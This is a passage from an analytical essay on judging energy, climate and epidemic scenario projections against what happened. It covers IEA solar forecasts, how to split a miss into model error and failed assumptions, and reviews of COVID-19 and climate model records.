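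If governments keep adding support for solar, a scenario that holds today's policies fixed should project too little of it year after year, even if the model is perfect. These misses don't refute the scenario's claim about what would happen under today's policies, but they do show that anyone who uses it as a forecast will predictably underestimate solar.

Pielke notes that real solar additions also far exceeded those in the IEA's normative scenarios. Frozen policies can't explain this miss, because these scenarios assume that governments do whatever the goal requires. Nuclear generation has been below every one of those scenarios since 2010, which weakens the possible defence that the IEA expected the world to reach the goal with more of something else, such as nuclear power. This looks more like a persistent misjudgement of the two technologies than a series of unlucky assumptions about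 policy, although governments' failure to follow the scenarios may account for some of the nuclear gap.

### When is a future possible?

Events can show that an outcome was possible, but they can hardly show that it was impossible. If the world has 450 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050, the 825 GW in the Current Policies Scenario may still have been possible in 2026. To argue that it was impossible, critics need other evidence, such as how fast anyone can build reactors. Researchers likewise had to rely on other evidence to judge the emissions pathway RCP8.5 implausible long before 2100.

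Developers therefore need a rule for deciding which futures to include. Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, contrasts two in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*. Modal inductivism includes a future only once someone has shown that it is possible, for instance by producing it with a credible model. Modal falsificationism includes every future until someone has shown that it is impossible. Betz argues that the IPCC's 2001 report implicitly followed the inductivist rule, so its range excluded any amount of warming that no model had produced, even if nobody had ruled it out. He argues that this violated the precautionary principle in the 1992 climate convention.

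The choice of rule also determines what a miss means. Curry (2012), in *Philosophical reflections on climate model projections*, describes a range built on the inductivist rule as a lower bound on the full range of uncertainty, so an outcome outside it does little to discredit it. But if a developer claims to have left out only impossible futures, a single outcome outside the range proves that the developer wrongly ruled something out.

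In practice, the inductivist rule leaves out dangers that nobody has modelled yet, while the falsificationist rule lets in almost anything we know little about. In a later paper, *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) proposes reporting different kinds of possibility separately, so that policymakers could see which futures scientists have shown to be possible, which they have ruled out and which someone has merely suggested.

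Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, wants a stricter standard for the possibilities people should act on. A six-year-old may be unable to rule out that the six-year-old next door has hacked into an offline computer game, but only because the first child knows so little about hacking. Katzav also rejects Betz's definition of the possible as whatever is consistent with everything we know, because no study can check a climate prediction against all of it. On Katzav's definition, a future is possible if we don't know it to be false and it is consistent with a roughly correct picture of how the relevant part of the world works. To show that a future is possible, one has to show that something like the present circumstances and known mechanisms could bring it about.

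Solar's actual growth might well have met this standard in 2012. Manufacturers knew how to build more factories, and costs had been falling as production grew. If so, the IEA left out a possibility it could have established at the time, which is a better criticism than that it failed to predict the future.

In *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023), the philosopher of science Corey Dethier argues that talking only of possibilities discards knowledge. Models going back to the 1970s predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well, so someone who had no idea what to expect should put more trust in values close to the models' results. If the results show only what is possible, we also can't use them to find the limits of what is possible. Dethier allows that scientists might report only possibilities at the end of their work, as they round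 a final measurement, but rounding at every step can produce a wrong answer.

Katzav replies that we can't tell from a model's success in one respect how its known flaws affect its other predictions. Around 2010, climate models needed about ten times as much fresh water to simulate the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents as the best estimates of the amount that had caused past collapses. When models share such flaws, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

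The disagreement is largely about how far one can generalise from a track record, which for energy scenarios probably depends on the quantity being projected. The IEA's projections of total energy demand have been accurate enough to justify some confidence that actual demand will be close to them. Its solar projections have not been accurate enough for that, so it would be safer to treat them as possibilities.

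A middle way is to give each outcome a degree of possibility that serves as an upper limit on its probability. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 flips with a match between two obscure teams that have never met. A forecaster might give even odds for both, but only the coin's odds rest on evidence, and degrees of possibility can express this difference. An upper limit is also testable, since outcomes with a limit of 10% shouldn't occur much more than 10% of the time. Katzav rejects this interpretation because it brings back the probabilities that the approach was meant to avoid. That may be so, but without some such limit it is hard to see how events could count against a degree of possibility.

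Scenario planners usually speak of plausibility but disagree on what it means. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable", which is close to Katzav's standard. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin traced the history of the two terms and found that planners had mostly treated them as alternatives, and had even divided into schools over them. Ramírez and Selin recommend combining the two in various ways.

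The contrast between plausible and probable may also be smaller than planners think. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) review research suggesting that people find a future plausible when it fits what they already know. In their own experiment, people asked for extreme but "plausible" values chose much the same ones as people asked for extreme but "probable" values. If people judge plausibility by familiarity, a set of plausible scenarios will tend to leave out the breaks with the past that Wack most wanted managers to consider.

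### Goals and decisions

An unmet goal is weak evidence that the goal was unachievable, because people may not have tried. Evidence against feasibility has to come from the individual steps. For example, a government might pay for reactors on the schedule in the IEA's net-zero scenario and find that they take twice as long to build. Such evidence can arrive decades before the scenario's 2050 deadline.

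A scenario's usefulness depends even less on whether it came true. Rehearsing one oil crisis may help managers cope with a different one, and managers who foresaw a crisis may still respond badly. Testing whether scenarios are useful would require comparing the decisions of managers who used them with those of similar managers who didn't.

But some uses of scenarios depend on how well they cover the possible outcomes. National Grid has used a method called "least worst regret", in which planners calculate how much more each option would cost than the best option in each scenario, then choose the option whose largest extra cost is smallest. The company presented the method's lack of probabilities as a benefit, provided that the scenarios cover a range of credible outcomes. Wheatcroft and colleagues object that anyone who omits a scenario as too unlikely has already judged its probability.

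This judgement can change the decision. Suppose the council must choose between a small and a large charging network, and wants to limit how much more it might spend than the cheaper option would have cost. With 5,000 electric cars, the small network costs £10 million and the large one £14 million. With 8,000 cars, the small network needs extensions and costs £16 million in total, while the large one still costs £14 million. The most the council could overspend is £2 million with the small network and £4 million with the large one, so it builds the small one. If the consultant had included a scenario with 12,000 cars, where the small network costs £26 million and the large one £18 million, the largest overspend with the small network would have been £8 million, and the council would have built the large one. If the town does end up with 12,000 cars, the omission costs the council £8 million,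 even though the consultant never presented any of the scenarios as a forecast.

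## How to separate wrong assumptions from a wrong model

When solar power grows far more than a scenario projected, the scenario's developer can blame governments for changing their policies, and critics can blame the model. Both may be partly right. Howerton and Lessler, who study infectious diseases, have a method for dividing the error between the two causes. It applies to any projection that depends on stated conditions, but it requires a number that nobody can observe.

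### Dividing a miss in two

Call the conditions that a scenario assumed *a* and the conditions that actually came about *r*. *M*(*a*) is the number the model projected under the assumed conditions, and *W*(*r*) is the outcome in the real world. The missing number is *W*(*a*), the outcome the world would have produced if the assumed conditions had come about. Then:

*M*(*a*) − *W*(*r*) = [*M*(*a*) − *W*(*a*)] + [*W*(*a*) − *W*(*r*)]

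The left side is the observed deviation, which anyone can calculate by subtracting the outcome from the projection. The first bracket is model miscalibration and the second is scenario deviation. The equation is always true because it only subtracts *W*(*a*) and adds it back.

Suppose a model projects that a country will add 100 GW of solar capacity if its subsidy stays the same. In one case the government raises the subsidy, and in another it cuts it. Suppose also that we somehow know how much capacity the country would have added under the old subsidy.

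| Invented figures, in GW | Subsidy raised | Subsidy cut |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, *M*(*a*) | 100 | 100 |
| Additions had the subsidy stayed the same, *W*(*a*) | 140 | 130 |
| Actual additions, *W*(*r*) | 160 | 105 |
| Model miscalibration | −40 | −30 |
| Scenario deviation | −20 | +25 |
| Observed deviation | −60 | −5 |
| Total error | 60 | 55 |

In the first case, the higher subsidy explains only a third of the miss, so the developer can't blame it all on the government. In the second, the projection looks almost perfect, but only because the subsidy cut happened to cancel most of the model's error. Howerton and Lessler therefore add up the two parts without their signs and call the result the total error:

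total error = |*M*(*a*) − *W*(*a*)| + |*W*(*a*) − *W*(*r*)|

By this measure the near match is almost as bad as the obvious miss.

Errors also cancel in practice. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) that several climate models of the 1970s projected later temperatures quite well. These models ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, so they projected too much warming for a given change in the atmosphere. But they also included only carbon dioxide, so the change they assumed was too small.

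A more recent example comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the British government's official economic forecasts. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), its March 2024 forecast of government receipts for the following financial year was about right because its errors offset each other. Unexpected changes in the economy added £20 billion to receipts, while other errors in the forecast made it about £20 billion too high.

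Howerton and Lessler think miscalibration matters most, because people make decisions by comparing the modelled scenarios. A government deciding whether to raise a subsidy needs accurate projections for both options, including the one it will reject. But someone who used the scenario as a forecast is affected by the whole observed deviation, whatever caused it.

### Three ways to estimate the missing number

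Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to assess miscalibration without observing *W*(*a*). To see how they work, suppose the consultant from the earlier example made the same projections for each of 50 similar towns. The model projects 5,000 electric cars under the old grant of £1,000 per car. It adds 300 cars for every extra £100, so it projects 8,000 if the grant doubles to £2,000. Each town then chose a grant between these two amounts.

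The simplest method is to score only the scenarios whose assumptions came close to events. If a town that paid £1,200 is counted as close to the old grant, the projection of 5,000 cars will look 600 too low even if the model is perfect, because the town will have 5,600. A stricter definition of "close" reduces this problem but may leave no towns to score. The method also can't test scenarios that were far from events. Researchers have used it on projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, but Howerton and Lessler recommend it only when the alternatives are impossible.

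A second method is to rerun the model with each town's actual grant and look for a pattern in the errors. Suppose the reruns are 500 cars too low in towns that paid £1,200 and 1,500 too low in towns that paid £1,800. If the errors follow a straight line, the model was about 170 cars too low for the old £1,000 grant and about 1,830 too low for the new £2,000 one. This method requires many towns with different grants, and the grants must not be related to the model's errors for some other reason. Whoever reruns the model must also use nothing else learned since the original projection.

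The third method uses the outcomes and needs no rerun. In this example, the towns that paid £1,200 have 6,100 cars and those that paid £1,800 have 8,900. A straight line through these numbers gives about 5,170 cars at £1,000 and 9,830 at £2,000, which can be compared with the projections of 5,000 and 8,000. But towns differ in other ways. If richer towns pay higher grants and their residents would have bought more electric cars anyway, the line overstates the effect of the grant. The analyst has to identify, measure and adjust for such differences, which is a common problem in inferring causes from data.

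The second and third methods agree here because all the relationships are straight lines. In an epidemic, vaccination also protects people who haven't had the vaccine, so the number of infections doesn't fall in a straight line as coverage rises. If a model includes this mechanism, its errors may follow a simple pattern even though infections don't, which can make the errors easier to estimate than the outcomes.

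### The methods in a simulated epidemic

Howerton and Lessler tested the methods on a simulated outbreak so that *W*(*a*) would be known. The outbreak spread through 50 locations, where each infected person would infect between two and three others if nobody was immune. Several imperfect models projected the size of the outbreak in each location if 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated. Actual coverage was a random value between the two. Because Howerton and Lessler had written the simulation's equations, they could also calculate what would have happened at exactly 30% and 50%.

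Scoring only the closer scenario gave biased results for both levels of vaccination. The difference between actual and assumed coverage sometimes cancelled a bad projection's error, which made it look good, and sometimes made an almost perfect projection look bad. The bias was larger in locations where actual coverage was further from the scenario.

The other two methods estimated the average error about equally well, and better than the first. Howerton and Lessler also tested whether each method recovered the full distribution of errors across locations, for 20 combinations of model and scenario. Rerunning the models and fitting the errors succeeded in 14, and estimating the outcomes succeeded in 10. A method succeeded if a statistical test found no significant difference between the estimated and true distributions, which is weaker than showing that they were the same.

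Even so, Howerton and Lessler prefer to estimate the outcomes in most cases. One reason is that a mistake in the estimate shifts the apparent error of every model equally, so we can still tell which model did better. Another is that the simulation favored rerunning the models, since it assumed that every rerun was honest and exact.

The simulation was easier than a real epidemic in other ways too. The models had roughly the same structure as the simulated world, and the data contained no measurement errors. The statistical fits could also use the true rate at which the disease spread in each location, which nobody would know in a real epidemic. This information was essential for estimating the outcomes but made little difference to fitting the errors. If a method recovers the distribution in only half to two-thirds of cases under these conditions, we should expect it to do worse with real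 scenarios.

### One world instead of fifty locations

A global energy scenario has only one outcome, so there are no other locations from which to estimate the missing number, but countries or regions might serve as substitutes. *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models* (Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2022) ran a model of the electricity sector for 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019. *Model evaluation and hindcasting* (Chaturvedi, Kim and colleagues, 2013) set up a model of energy use in American buildings with 1990 data, ran it forward and compared the results with estimates for individual states.

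But countries influence one another in ways that the simulated locations did not. If many governments subsidise solar power, manufacturers build more factories and panels become cheaper, even in countries whose policies haven't changed. Comparing countries can therefore show what happens when one government freezes its policies while others keep changing theirs. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario freezes policies everywhere at once, which no country has experienced.

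Policies also respond to outcomes. A government may cut a subsidy because more people than expected have claimed it, so a low subsidy can coincide with fast growth. In the simulation, vaccination coverage was random and did not depend on the size of the outbreak.

Climate researchers have found a partial way to test a model without rerunning history under the scenario's assumptions. Hausfather and colleagues compared each model's projected warming per unit of forcing with the observed ratio. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from an increase in forcing of 2 watts per square metre, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.3°C. The model projected twice the actual warming but the right amount per watt, so the error came from the assumed forcing and counts as scenario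 deviation. Multiplying the warming per watt by 3.7 watts, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives a result in degrees, here 1.1°C for both the model and the world.

The test works when forcing changes slowly, because warming is then roughly proportional to forcing. It can fail when the assumed forcing path is very different from the real one. A 1988 climate model passed the test in two of its scenarios and failed in the third, where forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. Hausfather and colleagues treat the failure as a limitation of the test, since all three scenarios came from the same model.

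Solar power has no similar ratio. Its growth depends on subsidies, the cost of panels, grid connections and much else, and the importance of each can change. For example, a subsidy that was decisive when panels were expensive may hardly matter once they are cheap. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020) describes this as a basic obstacle to testing energy models, because the results of a test against past events apply to the future only if causes keep working in the same way. It adds that a model with a 30-year horizon takes 30 years to test, by which time it is useless for planning.

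AI scenarios that cover only a few years avoid the long wait, but not the other problems. The few companies that build the most capable systems use similar chips and learn from one another's methods, so they are hardly independent locations. Suppose a scenario assumes that AI tools will double the productivity of AI researchers. Checking this assumption would require knowing how much those researchers would have achieved without the tools, which is another unobserved outcome.

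### What counts as an assumption?

It is easy to measure how far a scenario's assumed vaccination coverage was from reality because coverage is a percentage, but policy has no such unit. *The CAPMF Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the OECD's climate policy database, which tracks 130 variables, grouped into 56 policies, for 50 countries. One could combine these into a single score, but a country that replaced a generous solar subsidy with a strict building code might keep the same score, even though its solar growth would probably slow.

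Budget agencies avoid the problem by estimating the effect of each new law separately. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget assuming that current laws will stay in force. When the year is over, the CBO (2026) adjusts its projection for any laws passed after the projection was made, using the estimates that it and the staff of a congressional tax committee made around the time Congress passed each law. If an estimate was wrong, the mistake remains in the projection and counts as an error.

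The IEA could do something similar. Whenever a government adopted an important policy after publication, the agency would estimate how many gigawatts the policy would add. A later evaluation would then add these estimates to the original projection. This would be harder than for a budget, since many governments are involved and their policies interact, but it would limit how much of a miss the IEA could attribute to new policies.

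Someone still has to decide which changes qualify for an adjustment. The CBO adjusts for new laws but not for most decisions by the president's administration, because it finds their effects hard to separate from everything else. That choice made a large difference in 2025, when the administration raised tariffs sharply. The CBO's January revenue projection was $203 billion too low, but only $89 billion too low without customs duties. Its deficit projection was $101 billion too large with customs duties, but $13 billion too small without them.

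The cost of solar panels raises the same issue. In the earlier invented case, the model projected 100 GW and the country would have added 140 GW under the old subsidy. Suppose 25 of the missing 40 GW came about because panels became cheaper than they were in the model. If the cost is a result of the model, miscalibration is −40 GW and scenario deviation is −20 GW. If the cost is one of the scenario's assumptions, miscalibration is −15 GW and scenario deviation is −45 GW. The total miss is 60 GW either way, but a developer who can choose how to classify the cost after the event can shift most of the model's share of the miss to the assumptions.

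### Rerunning a model with hindsight

Even an honest rerun divides the miss slightly differently from Howerton and Lessler's equation. In the same example, suppose the model projects 110 GW when given the higher subsidy. Because the model underestimates how strongly people respond to subsidies, the rerun suggests that the change in subsidy explains only 10 GW of the miss, when its true effect was 20 GW.

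The more serious problem is that modellers who rerun a model know what happened. They may have changed the model since the original projection, partly in response to those events. Hausfather and colleagues warn that a model's ability to reproduce the past isn't always independent of how modellers tuned it.

Using later data can affect a test of a model. In *Global energy model hindcasting*, Fujimori, Dai and colleagues simulated world energy use from 1981 to 2010 with a model whose base year was 2005. The model reproduced total energy use well, and oil and gas use less well. Its results were better for years closer to 2005, as one would expect of a model fitted to that year, but someone making a projection in 1981 wouldn't have had data from 2005.

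Researchers can reduce the advantage of hindsight by limiting the data a method may use. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests the idea that a technology's cost falls in a regular way as producers make more of it. For each past year, the test estimates the relationship between production and cost from earlier data only, usually five years of growth rates, and then forecasts later costs using the real figures for later production. Wrong assumptions about production therefore can't cause the errors, which instead measure how well the relationship predicts cost. The researchers still knew some of the history when they chose which relationship to test.

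A better safeguard is to preserve the model as it was, and Howerton and Lessler suggest building a simpler substitute in advance that can estimate what the model would project under any conditions. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this more practical in *ML-IAM v1.0* by training machine-learning systems to imitate 15 families of the large models behind many climate scenarios. These imitations take at most about a second per scenario, while the originals take between three minutes and eight hours. On data not used in training, they explain more than 97% of the variation in the originals' results.

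If a developer published such an imitation with its scenarios, anyone could later enter the real conditions without asking the developer to rerun the model. But this works only if the conditions that changed are among the imitation's inputs. Of the 42 inputs that Shin and colleagues use, 37 describe the costs, efficiency and lifetimes of power plants, and the only climate policy is a carbon price, so a critic couldn't directly enter a new solar subsidy or a fuel-economy standard.

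The OBR published a set of scenarios in July 2020, early in the pandemic, and receipts in 2024–25 were £180 billion above the central one. It couldn't calculate how much of that gap the economy explained. For its ordinary forecasts, it does this using rules of thumb about how changes in the economy affect tax receipts, but it hadn't prepared any that fitted the 2020 scenario.

### Designing scenarios that can be tested

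Much of this depends on choices developers make before running a model. Scenarios should differ in conditions that people can measure afterwards, preferably on a continuous scale. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that some conditions remain unknown even after the event, such as how well a new variant of a virus escapes existing immunity. In an energy scenario, the subsidy per kilowatt or the average wait for a grid connection would be easier to check than "weak institutions".

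It also helps to vary one condition at a time or, with two conditions, to run every combination. The IEA's two exploratory scenarios change policy and technology together. It could instead run four that combine frozen or tightening policies with slow or fast technology. Testing the results statistically also requires real conditions to differ enough between countries or regions, which is a reason to publish regional as well as global figures.

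Runge and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing how far apart the assumed values should be. When the values are close together, it is more reasonable to assume a straight line between them, which makes it easier to judge an outcome that falls in the middle. When they are far apart, the effect of the condition is easier to see and the scenarios cover more of what could happen.

Howerton and Lessler recommend writing an evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, so that nobody can later choose the rules that make the model look best. For a solar scenario, the plan could name the data source for installed capacity and the years in which the developer will check it. It could also state how close the actual subsidy must be to the assumed one for a direct comparison, and whether the cost of panels counts as an assumption or a result. Assumptions shared by all the scenarios, such as economic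 growth, need the same decision.

The plan should also record what each scenario is for. Runge and colleagues looked back at 17 rounds of COVID-19 scenarios and found it hard to recover the purpose of each, although several of them had helped design the rounds. Some scenarios are worth publishing even though nobody can test them directly. The first round included a scenario with no vaccination, although health authorities had already approved a vaccine and factories were making it. Nobody expected that future, but the modellers needed the scenario to estimate how many infections vaccination would prevent.

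## What comparisons of past projections with events have found

If scenario projections miss mainly because their assumptions fail, the errors should shrink when researchers correct for those assumptions. Howerton and Lessler note that researchers rarely check scenario projections against events, so there is little evidence. The most careful studies are about COVID-19 and the climate. Studies of the IEA's scenarios also cover a long record, but they mostly compare projections with events without separating the errors caused by failed assumptions from other errors.

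### COVID-19 in the United States

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under shared assumptions. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections, covering periods of 12 to 52 weeks. Each round had four scenarios. In every round after the first, the scenarios combined two values of one uncertain condition with two values of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more contagious or less contagious variant.

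Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first checked whether real conditions had fallen between the two values the scenarios assumed. They had enough data to check 19 conditions, and 14 passed. The bar was fairly low, since weekly vaccination passed if it lay between the high and low assumptions in at least half of the weeks. All eight biological conditions passed, such as how contagious a variant was or how fast immunity faded, but only six of the eleven vaccination conditions did. This is not very surprising, because the modellers were describing variants that scientists had already identified, whereas vaccination depended on the decisions of millions of people.

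Variants that nobody had identified yet were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant missing from the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16). The modellers needed about five weeks to publish projections after finishing the scenarios, and they abandoned one further round because Omicron arrived before they could release it.

To test the models separately from the assumptions, Howerton and colleagues dropped all weeks after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, a fifth of the projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the one or two scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to reality, judging by vaccination figures and the properties of the variants. They did not use case numbers to choose the scenarios, so they weren't picking whichever projection had turned out best.

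The Hub published 95% intervals, which should contain the real number 95% of the time if a scenario's assumptions hold. In the selected weeks, the combined projection's intervals contained the real number of cases 79% of the time, and the percentages for admissions and deaths were almost the same. For individual models, the figure was typically only about 40%. Howerton and colleagues describe the combined result as near the target, which seems generous, since the real number fell outside the intervals 21% of the time instead of 5%. Because the assumptions roughly held in these weeks, errors in the models probably caused most of the excess. But even the closest scenario could differ somewhat from events, and the evaluation doesn't adjust for that.

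Projections usually did worse when their assumptions had failed, though less consistently than the developers' defence suggests. The evaluation used a score that penalises both missing the outcome and having very wide intervals. Leaving out the weeks after an unforeseen variant gave an equal or better score in 64 of 84 comparisons. But those weeks also come late in the projection period, when projections tend to be less accurate anyway, so the variants may not fully explain the worse scores.

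A further comparison scored the closest scenarios, without the invalid weeks, against the other scenarios and the full projections. If the models were good, the closest scenarios should have scored best, and they did in 24 of 42 cases. In the other 18, a projection with worse assumptions scored better, presumably because its errors partly cancelled out.

The defence is particularly weak for the Delta wave of 2021. In two rounds, the scenarios assumed a range of contagiousness that, by most estimates, included Delta's real value, and in one of these rounds they also assumed a range of vaccination that included the actual level. The projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong, and they scored worse than those for any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that this happened because protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants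 in other ways, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. Counting these as failed assumptions too would excuse almost any miss.

Good assumptions seem to have improved the projections of the first Omicron wave. The modellers had early data from South Africa, all the assumed ranges included the real values, and the projections followed the wave well for three months. For cases and admissions, they were more accurate than forecasts other modellers had made just four weeks ahead. In the next round, however, the projections were poor even though the assumptions about fading immunity were sound. Some models gave very different results depending on how immunity faded over time, even when its average duration stayed the same.

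Over all rounds, the combined projection scored 39 to 58% better than a naive model in which the numbers stayed at their current level. The four-week forecasts were better still, although they had the advantage of newer data. The combined projection was poor at anticipating surges, showing a rise only 24% of the time when cases, admissions or deaths were rising. The rounds that failed on Delta were still useful, since they correctly projected that the epidemic would return.

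### Climate models since 1970

Climate researchers can correct for wrong assumptions more directly, by comparing warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, using temperatures up to 2017. They called a projection consistent with events if the 95% interval for the difference between the two included zero. By that test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent on temperature, and 14 were consistent on warming per unit of forcing.

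The number of projections that passed rose from 10 to 14 because five that had failed now passed and one that had passed, published by Mitchell in 1970, now failed. Mitchell's was one of the 1970s models whose errors cancelled each other out. Because the correction can also show that a projection was right by luck, it is more convincing than an excuse that developers raise only after a projection fails.

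The most famous of these projections come from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA and featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. The paper's middle scenario, which Hansen's team thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than it actually did, mainly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model still warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). This is within the margin of uncertainty, so the projection counts as consistent with observations on this measure, but the wrong assumptions about forcing explain only about half of the overestimate.

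Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 means perfect agreement and a score below 0 means that assuming no change at all would have done better. These are some of the scores before and after the correction:

| Projection | Skill for temperature | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
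| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The correction greatly improves the projections that critics most often criticize as too hot, but it makes others worse, and average skill doesn't change. More projections count as consistent partly because the second test can be easier to pass, since uncertainty about the real forcing widens the margins. Manabe's 1970 projection still passes after its skill drops to 0.51, because the uncertainty range for that score runs from −0.11 to 0.94.

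Hausfather's results therefore support the defence for particular projections, most strongly for those that assumed far too much forcing. Of the seven projections that failed the first test, four had too much warming and three too little, so the results show no tendency for the models to err in one direction.

### The IEA's record on demand, coal, solar and nuclear power

The IEA's errors look different because some have gone in the same direction for decades. The 2025 study by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, which they summarised in pv magazine, separates scenarios based on current policy from those that aim at a goal. It found that the IEA projected total energy demand well, which seems to be good evidence for the agency's model.

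But total demand was easy to project. Pielke, who went through the study's data, describes its actual growth as steady and almost linear, apart from interruptions by the financial crisis and the pandemic. A simple trend line might have done about as well as the IEA's model. To find out how much the model adds, one would need to compare the two, much as the COVID-19 evaluation used a naive model for comparison.

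A projected total can also be accurate when its parts are not, because errors such as too much coal and too little solar can partly offset each other. The IEA's current-policy scenarios of 2006 to 2008 showed a very large increase in electricity from coal. The IEA had cut that projection substantially by 2010 and made further large cuts in the editions of 2020 to 2022.

The goal-driven scenarios did less well on demand, which they showed levelling off from about 2020. Demand kept growing, but the mismatch mostly reflects an unmet goal and hardly any error in the model.

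The solar figures are harder to excuse in the same way. Of all the scenarios that Lopez, Keiner and Breyer examined, the 2022 net-zero scenario had the most solar power. Its annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. According to pv magazine, the world installed 593 GW in 2024. That is within about 10% of the peak, sixteen years early, and the world had not adopted anything like the scenario's climate policies. Additions could still fall, but the scenario clearly did not mark the limit of what was feasible.

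Lopez and colleagues attribute this partly to the model. It makes relatively little use of hydrogen and fuels produced with electricity, which could absorb surplus solar power, and it seems to include large grid batteries but not those in homes and cars. These faults are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the miss, because it rests on a comparison with the team's own projection, which nobody can check yet. That projection has 63.4 terawatts of solar worldwide in 2050, about four times the 15.5 in the IEA's net-zero scenario.

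Nuclear power has fallen short of the goal-driven scenarios. Pielke suggests that the IEA may have been too early rather than wrong, because there are now signs of a nuclear revival. A revival would mean that the projections were right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and a government that had planned its 2020 electricity supply around them would still have been short of power.

A review by Sven Teske, published by the University of Technology Sydney, found a similar pattern in the *Outlooks* from 2000 to 2020, which overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. The *Outlooks* left out some technologies, such as offshore wind, until these were already supplying significant amounts of electricity. Teske concludes that the IEA consistently favoured futures that would disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible.

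The errors alone can't establish that motive. Teske also produces rival scenarios with far more renewable energy, so he is not a neutral judge. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, the American energy research group NCEA sees the opposite bias, complaining that the IEA's scenarios of the past several years rested on aspirations and promises. The two complaints concern different periods and partly different fuels, so both could be partly right.

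### Can new policies explain the solar misses?

In April 2019 a group of critics wrote to the IEA about the central role of its New Policies Scenario. According to Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019), the agency replied that the scenario was a "mirror reflecting policies" and not an outcome it wanted, and that it had always used the scenario to show that governments needed to do more.

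An IEA representative expanded on this answer in the energy magazine FORESIGHT, saying that one target for solar capacity in 2020 had started at 1.8 GW, had risen to 100 GW within a few years and might rise again to between 130 and 150 GW. The IEA updates its scenario every year to include such changes. Repeated increases could explain why the scenario kept being too low.

Some evidence suggests that policies have drifted in one direction. ACCR (2025), a bulletin for investors from an Australian shareholder group, compared editions of the Current Policies Scenario. Total fossil fuel supply up to 2040 was 11% lower in the 2025 edition than in the 2015 edition, and 8% lower than in the 2019 edition. ACCR attributes this to new policies, but solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper between these editions, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

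The representative also admitted to FORESIGHT that the solar projections had been wrong, and said solar was growing faster partly because of what the IEA was telling policymakers. A minister might raise a subsidy in response to a low projection, but the same projection could put off investors. Only evidence about actual decisions could show which effect was stronger.

The IEA's own scenarios give a rough idea of how much of the gap new policies could explain. Koomey compared the solar figures in the 2017 and 2018 editions. In the New Policies Scenario, yearly additions stayed at around 100 GW for two decades. Even in the scenario with the most ambitious climate policies, they reached only about 200 GW by 2040. The world added three times as much in 2025. Policy could explain the whole gap only if governments did far more for solar than the most ambitious scenario assumed. They may have done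 so in some respects, for example by supporting panel factories, but that is unlikely to account for all of it.

The flat projections also fit badly with what was known about costs. Koomey notes that solar panels had become 20 to 25% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production. If the world has 500 GW of solar and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total grows fivefold, or by about 2.3 doublings, so panels should end up 40 to 49% cheaper. It would be odd if annual purchases did not rise after such a fall in price, under the same policies.

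The timing of the gap is another problem for the policy explanation. Governments need time to pass laws and developers need time to build, so unexpected policies should cause real additions to diverge from a projection gradually. But in a graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, which Koomey discusses, each edition's projection starts from the latest real figure and flattens almost immediately, while real additions keep rising.

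Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contained fixed limits on how much solar and wind power a grid could take. He recalls finding three layers of such limits in the US government's energy model in the 1990s, which held back wind power even under high carbon taxes. His example shows that modellers have built in such limits, but it doesn't show that the IEA did.

The IEA also publishes renewables forecasts, which, unlike scenarios with frozen policies, have to allow for policies that governments have yet to adopt. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, calculated for Carbon Brief that the agency expected 76% more growth in renewables in 2022 than it had two years before. The IEA attributed that year's increase to policies that governments had introduced largely in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and high fossil fuel prices.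 Few people had foreseen these events, so a single large revision isn't strong evidence of bias. It does suggest that the earlier forecasts were too low, and that the IEA underestimated renewables even when it didn't hold policies fixed.
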